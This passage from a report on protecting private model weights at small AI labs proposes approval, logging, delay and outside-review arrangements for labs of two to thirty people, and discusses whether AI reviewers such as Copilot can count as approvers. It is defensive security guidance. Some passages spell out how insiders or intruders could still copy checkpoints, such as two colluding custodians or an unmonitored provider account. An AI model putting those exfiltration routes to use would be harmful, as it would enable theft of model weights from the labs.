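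COSO recommends checking outputs across independent models and treating each output as a claim that needs validation. Buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee independence, since the two models may share much of their training text. GitHub's announcement gives no accuracy figures for Copilot, so a lab that wants to rely on it should measure its accuracy. The planted bad requests described earlier for human approvers would also work for testing an agent, which won't tire over repeated tests.

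An agent is safest as an additional check before a person decides. If a person accepts one bad request in ten and an agent accepts one in five, requiring both to approve reduces the rate to 2 percent, as long as their errors are independent. But the person may relax once the agent has approved. If the person then accepts half of the bad requests the agent approves, the combined rate rises to 10 percent, the same as without an agent.

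A lab can reduce this effect by having the person record a decision before seeing the agent's. This is awkward with Copilot because the overview comment of every review includes its assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even when its approvals don't count.

### What standards bodies and auditors accept

SLSA has the clearest rule on this, though it covers only source code. Its highest level requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, and it defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer can't be either of them. An organization may exempt a trusted robot from the rule, for example to let it move code between repositories, but the robot still can't count as a reviewer.

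Under this definition, changes written by agents can need more human review. A change Ines writes needs one reviewer, because she already counts as one trusted person, but a change an agent writes needs two. In a lab of two, both founders must therefore read everything their agents produce for a protected branch. GitHub is slightly less demanding. If Ines asks Copilot to write a change, somebody else has to approve it, because her own approval doesn't count towards the required number.

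This may no longer guarantee a second human once Copilot's approvals are switched on. The lab should test whether Ines can have Copilot write a harmless change and then merge it with only Copilot's approval.

NIST has not settled whether an AI agent may serve as an approver. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization so that nobody can later deny them, but take no position on agents as approvers. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which also announces a November 10, 2026 talk on the next steps.

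A second NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts NIST's security catalogue to AI systems. NIST renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". As of October 20, NIST still listed its guidance for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases.

Accounting guidance leaves more to judgment. COSO's paper on generative AI applies to all entities, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), so a small lab can use it. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to match the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use. Under that approach, an agent might approve a spelling correction in the documentation by itself, but a person would still need to approve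 a checkpoint export.

A brief search found no published auditor position on whether an AI approval counts as separation of duties. One practitioner, RK, asked on a forum run by Vanta, a compliance software vendor, whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for some changes, and what evidence the auditor had wanted (*AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*).

A lab that wants to try this should ask its auditor before the audit period begins and describe the control plainly, for example as "An AI reviewer that the requester cannot configure approves each change." Because a company writes its own controls for SOC 2, an auditor might accept this control and find that it worked as described. A customer could still conclude from the description that one researcher can change the export settings without another person's agreement.

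## Arrangements for labs of two, five, twelve and thirty people

The four designs below are for labs that keep their weights private. They combine second approvals, automation, waiting periods, logs and outsiders. The designs are proposals based on the staffing count and invented probabilities from earlier sections, and do not describe existing labs.

In all four labs, an export program with its own machine identity makes every copy, so no person executes an export. People still request exports, approve them, review the log and change the rules. Each of these duties conflicts with the other three, so separating them fully takes at least four people. The export program's code and settings count as rules, because anyone who could change them alone could also export a checkpoint alone. Every rule change therefore needs one person to propose it and another to approve it.

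### Two founders

| Part | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Requests | Either founder |
| Approves | The other founder |
| Executes | The export program, two days after the approval |
| Reviews the log | An outside reviewer, who can also cancel an export during the two days |
| Changes the rules | One founder proposes and the other approves, with the same delay |
| Automated | Copies, notices and forwarding of the log |
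| From outside | The reviewer, who also owns the account that stores the log |
| Conflicts that remain | Both founders take part in exports and in rule changes |
| Residual risk | The founders can take the weights together. An intruder with one login succeeds if the other founder approves carelessly and the reviewer misses the notice. |

The founders also split the root login between them.

The delay lets the reviewer stop a bad export without holding up good ones. Suppose, as before, that the other founder accepts one bad request in ten and the outside reviewer would accept one in four. If the reviewer reads notices on half of all days, independently from day to day, they see 75 percent of requests within two days and stop about 56 percent of all bad ones. About 4.4 percent of bad requests then succeed, compared with 10 percent with the founder alone. Requiring the reviewer's approval as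 well would stop more bad requests but, as calculated earlier, would make far more good ones miss their deadline. An intruder could wait until the reviewer is on holiday, when only the founder checks requests, so the lab should suspend exports during that time or name a deputy.

Two founders can't form an approval team on Amazon Web Services (AWS) by themselves, because AWS requires three approvers. AWS also warns that its approval service may not be the best choice for accounts outside AWS Organizations, its tool for managing several accounts. The founders may find it simpler to keep export requests as files in their code repository and have the export program act only on requests that the other founder has approved there.

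### Five researchers

In the lab of five, Karim and Lena administer the cloud account. Ines, Jonas and Mila have no administrative powers over it, but Mila owns the separate account that stores the log.

| Part | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Requests | Any of the five |
| Approves | Any other researcher; neither administrator can approve their own request |
| Executes | The export program |
| Reviews the log | Mila, every working day, or a colleague if Mila took part in the export |
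| Changes the rules | Karim or Lena proposes, somebody else approves, and the change takes effect after 24 hours |
| Automated | Copies, file hashes, notices and forwarding of the log |
| From outside | A director receives an alarm if the log stops |
| Conflicts that remain | None when all five are at work. When somebody is away, one person may take part in both an export and a rule change. |
| Residual risk | Any two people who conspire may succeed, as may an intruder who deceives one approver |

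Before the export program, when one administrator was absent, the other had to both run exports and be responsible for the rules. The program removes that problem. Most exports also need no rule change, so an absence usually causes the lab no trouble.

The lab has to check whether its software counts a requester's own approval. Classmethod's guide to the data platform Snowflake explains that a requester who is on the list of approvers can approve their own request unless the customer switches self-approval off. Requiring two approvals doesn't solve this, because the requester's own still counts as one of them and only one colleague has to agree.

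### A copy over the weekend

Suppose Ines learns on Friday evening that a compute provider new to the lab can start her training run on Monday morning. She needs an 800-gigabyte checkpoint there by Sunday night.

| Time | What happens | What the request waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Ines files the request | The provider is not on the list of recipients |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | Karim checks the signed contract and proposes adding the provider's storage address | A second person |
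| Friday, 9 p.m. | Jonas phones Ines, compares the address with the contract and approves the new recipient | The 24-hour delay, during which anyone can object |
| Saturday, 9 p.m. | The new recipient takes effect | Approval of the export itself |
| Sunday, 10 a.m. | Jonas approves the export, and the program makes the copy in about eleven minutes | Nothing |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Mila matches the log entry to the approval | |

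The request takes 40 hours, including the deliberate 24-hour delay. If the lab had added the provider to the list when it signed the contract, Ines could have had her copy on Friday evening.

Jonas approves both the recipient and the export, which a stricter lab would not allow. If each colleague is independently reachable half the time at a weekend, Ines has a 62.5 percent chance of reaching an administrator and one other person. Requiring a third colleague to approve the export would reduce her chance to 31 percent. The looser rule is reasonable here because Karim, not Jonas, proposed the address.

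*Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an internal guide at the software company Emarsys, requires employees to get approval from a colleague or manager for extra access during business hours, but allows them full access without approval during on-call hours. The access is still temporary and leaves an audit record. This helps engineers repair a broken service at night, but a thief who wanted model weights could wait for on-call hours. A lab could instead let one administrator cut off access in an emergency but never grant it.

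AWS has a similar process for backups. A customer uses a different account to request access to a backup vault, and an approval team votes on the request. If the team approves, AWS automatically shares the vault with that account. It logs each request and approval. Ines could use this process if the lab kept the checkpoint in such a vault and the new machines ran in an AWS account.

Jonas's phone call would probably stop an intruder who had Ines's login. Two dishonest colleagues would have a better chance. Karim and Jonas, for example, could add a recipient they control, wait a day, then request and approve an export to it, unless one of the other three read the notice and objected.

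Ines could still cheat alone. If she opened the account at the new provider, she is its only administrator, and the lab's approvals and delays don't apply there. On Sunday afternoon she, or anyone who had stolen her login for that account, could copy the checkpoint anywhere. Before the program copies anything, the lab should therefore split the account's root login, restrict access to the file and have the access log sent to Mila. Karim and Jonas can do this during the 24-hour delay.

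Mila can begin on Monday with the weekend's entries. The Office of the Washington State Auditor similarly recommends a report for payments that flags transactions posted outside regular working hours.

### Twelve people

A lab of twelve has enough people to make security one person's main duty and to limit exports to a small group of custodians.

| Part | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Requests | A researcher asks, and one of four custodians files the request |
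| Approves | Another custodian |
| Executes | The export program |
| Reviews the log | The security lead, every working day, with a trained deputy |
| Changes the rules | One of two infrastructure engineers proposes and the other approves |
| Automated | As in the lab of five, plus a daily comparison of copies with approvals |
| From outside | A director receives the log alarms and checks a sample of the security lead's reviews each quarter |
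| Conflicts that remain | None on an ordinary day. When an engineer is away, a custodian approves rule changes. |
| Residual risk | Two custodians can conspire, and the lab depends heavily on one person's reading of the log |

Researchers have to ask a custodian to file their requests because this reduces the number of pairs of people who could steal a checkpoint. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, as assumed earlier, at least two of the twelve are compromised in about 0.62 percent of years. If anyone could request an export but only a custodian could approve it, the lab would be exposed in about 0.36 percent of years. If both steps need custodians, the figure falls to 0.06 percent. Shared failures, such as a flaw in every laptop, would raise all three figures.

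The security lead can advise on the access rules but should not have permission to change them. The work seems to belong together, but putting the security lead in charge of the rules too would recreate the conflict that NIST singles out, in which one person administers both access and the audit record.

The security lead also needs to take holidays. The Office of the Washington State Auditor advises small governments to enforce annual leave for financial staff and to have somebody else do their work while they are away. A deputy who reads the log for two weeks may notice entries that the security lead missed or chose to ignore.

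### Thirty people

A lab of thirty can separate most conflicting duties with its own staff and still have people to cover for absences.

| Part | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Requests | A researcher asks, and one of five custodians files the request |
| Approves | Another custodian, from a different research team |
| Executes | The export program |
| Reviews the log | One of two security employees, in alternate weeks |
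| Changes the rules | One of three administrators proposes and another approves |
| Automated | As in the lab of twelve, plus withdrawal of access when somebody changes jobs |
| From outside | A yearly audit and a test by hired attackers |
| Conflicts that remain | None that a shortage of staff explains, but founders may still try to override the rules |
| Residual risk | Two custodians can conspire, and old permissions can accumulate unnoticed |

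The three groups contain ten people in total and do not overlap. If each person is independently away one working day in twenty, at least two custodians, two administrators and one log reviewer are present on about 99 percent of days. The other twenty employees have no part in exports, so a thief who stole one of their logins could not use it to request one.

A lab this size might want a research manager to approve a request before a custodian does. Google Cloud's access manager supports two levels of approval and lets each person approve only once, even if they belong to both levels. Google Cloud says two-level approval is a preview feature and requires the Premium or Enterprise tier of its security product.

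### What the designs cost

The next table assumes that each approval takes ten minutes, including time to check the contract or the proposed change. The labs of two and five each export one checkpoint a month, the lab of twelve exports one a week, and the lab of thirty exports three a week. From smallest to largest, the labs make one, two, five and twelve rule changes a week. The outside reviewer spends an hour a week reading the founders' log, while the three larger labs spend 15, 30 and 60 minutes on theirs each working day.

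| People | Approvals a week | Hours spent approving | Hours spent on the log | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1, by the outsider | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.6% |

Reviewing training code before it runs on the real model can take much more time. If each researcher submits three changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, the lab spends an hour per researcher, or 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. A lab that reviews its code for mistakes already spends most of this time. The table also leaves out time lost to waiting, which may annoy researchers more than the approvals do.

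The founders' main cash expense is the outside reviewer. One hour a week at an assumed $150 an hour comes to $7,800 a year, though fees will vary with the reviewer's skill and how quickly they must respond. Approval software can cost nothing extra, since AWS announced in February 2026 that multi-party approval with emailed codes was available at no additional charge.

### One week to start

A lab that can spare only one week should add the controls in this order:

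1. On Monday, require a physical security key for every login, split the root login and invite the approvers.
2. On Tuesday, send the access log to write-once storage in an account that no administrator of the main account controls.
3. On Wednesday, back up the most important checkpoints where no single person can delete them.
4. On Thursday, move training and evaluation to machine identities and withdraw people's standing access to the files.
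5. On Friday, require approval for exports and rule changes, then test both with a worthless file.

Security keys come first because they take a few hours to set up and make stolen passwords much less useful. The log comes next because the lab can't reconstruct events it didn't record, and the log will then cover the week's other changes. Backups have to be ready before Thursday, when a mistake in the new permissions could let a job overwrite a checkpoint.

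Approval comes last because it protects little while researchers can still copy the files directly. But if the lab uses Amazon's service, it has to invite the approvers on Monday. According to AWS, an administrator first activates a service that manages the company's users, then creates a team of three to 20 approvers, which becomes active only when every invited approver has accepted. One person on leave can therefore delay it. On Friday, the lab can use the test approvals that AWS introduced in March to confirm that everyone responds.

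The two founders should also use the week to find their reviewer, because otherwise nobody independent reads the log. Code review and a cap on outgoing data can wait until the following weeks, since both change researchers' daily work. Until the lab adds them, a dishonest researcher can still use a training job to take the weights.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, lists backups and encryption of stored weights among its foundational practices. Wednesday's work covers the backups. Encryption is worth turning on immediately if the provider offers it.

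### What small labs publish

Small labs publish little that would allow a close comparison. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, most of them very large. Magic, the small lab described earlier, is the closest to these designs, but it promises strong access controls and internal compartmentalization only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks.

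Access controls are easier to install before people depend on open access, and a lab may not recognize a dangerous model until after somebody has copied it. The designs here therefore require approvals and restricted access from the start, whatever the model can do. Magic's approach does avoid burdening researchers when a model is harmless, and Magic's published policy may not describe everything the company does.

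Cohere, a larger company in METR's review, gives employees access only when they need it and restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly. This is similar to withdrawing standing access on Thursday.

Other small companies publish rules or audit results on related subjects. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has an *Internal Infohazard Policy* under which it marks each project as secret, private or public, and shares secret projects only with selected individuals. This limits who learns about the research but doesn't divide a task between two people. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers how outsiders should report security flaws.

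Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports an audit with no exceptions and a public summary, but doesn't describe who can access model weights. Inference's *Trust Center* lists the titles of controls, including access reviews and a list of users with their roles, but these titles don't show whether one of those users could copy a checkpoint alone. Featherless' *Trust Center* gives September 1, 2026 as the start of the company's first SOC 2 Type II observation period. Featherless runs open models for its customers, so it has less reason than Magic to fear weight theft.

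### When to redesign

Once the lab has its first outside customer, it may hold that customer's data or send the customer checkpoints, and the customer may ask for a SOC 2 report. *SOC 2 compliance for startups and first-timers (part 2)* warns that controls must change as a company and its customers change, and that giving everyone access to everything has "a very short shelf life". At this point, the two founders should expect to formalize their reviewer's work with a contract, a deputy and written records.

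A lab has reason to redesign its arrangements when its models become more dangerous, even if nobody joins or leaves. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the leading ones, starts with inexpensive tests and adds stronger security when a model's scores pass set thresholds. If a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, the template calls for protection against most cybercriminals and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3. If a model could automate AI research, it calls for protection against the most capable states, which none of these four designs provides. The template's sample scores come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so a lab would have to replace them.

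Once a model has passed those scores, the template also requires a new evaluation whenever a later model uses at least four times as much effective computation as the last one evaluated. A lab could use the same threshold to decide when to reconsider its controls. Judging by Magic's September figures, its largest current run used about ten times as much computation as the one before, so a single new run can exceed that threshold. Magic plans to release an updated policy that covers when it may deploy a model and its safety requirements during training.

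When an administrator leaves, the lab should remove their access the same day, replace any root credential or key share they held, and read their recent log entries. If Karim left the lab of five, Lena would be the only person who could propose rule changes. The lab can prepare by training Jonas now and giving him the permissions only when he needs them, which avoids a third administrative login in the meantime.

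A lab should also redesign its arrangement as it grows, even if nothing has gone wrong. It should repeat the staffing count after each hire, counting only people competent to do the job. If someone else could now review the log but an administrator still does, the lab can no longer cite its small size as the reason for the conflict. It has to separate the duties or give an auditor a different reason.
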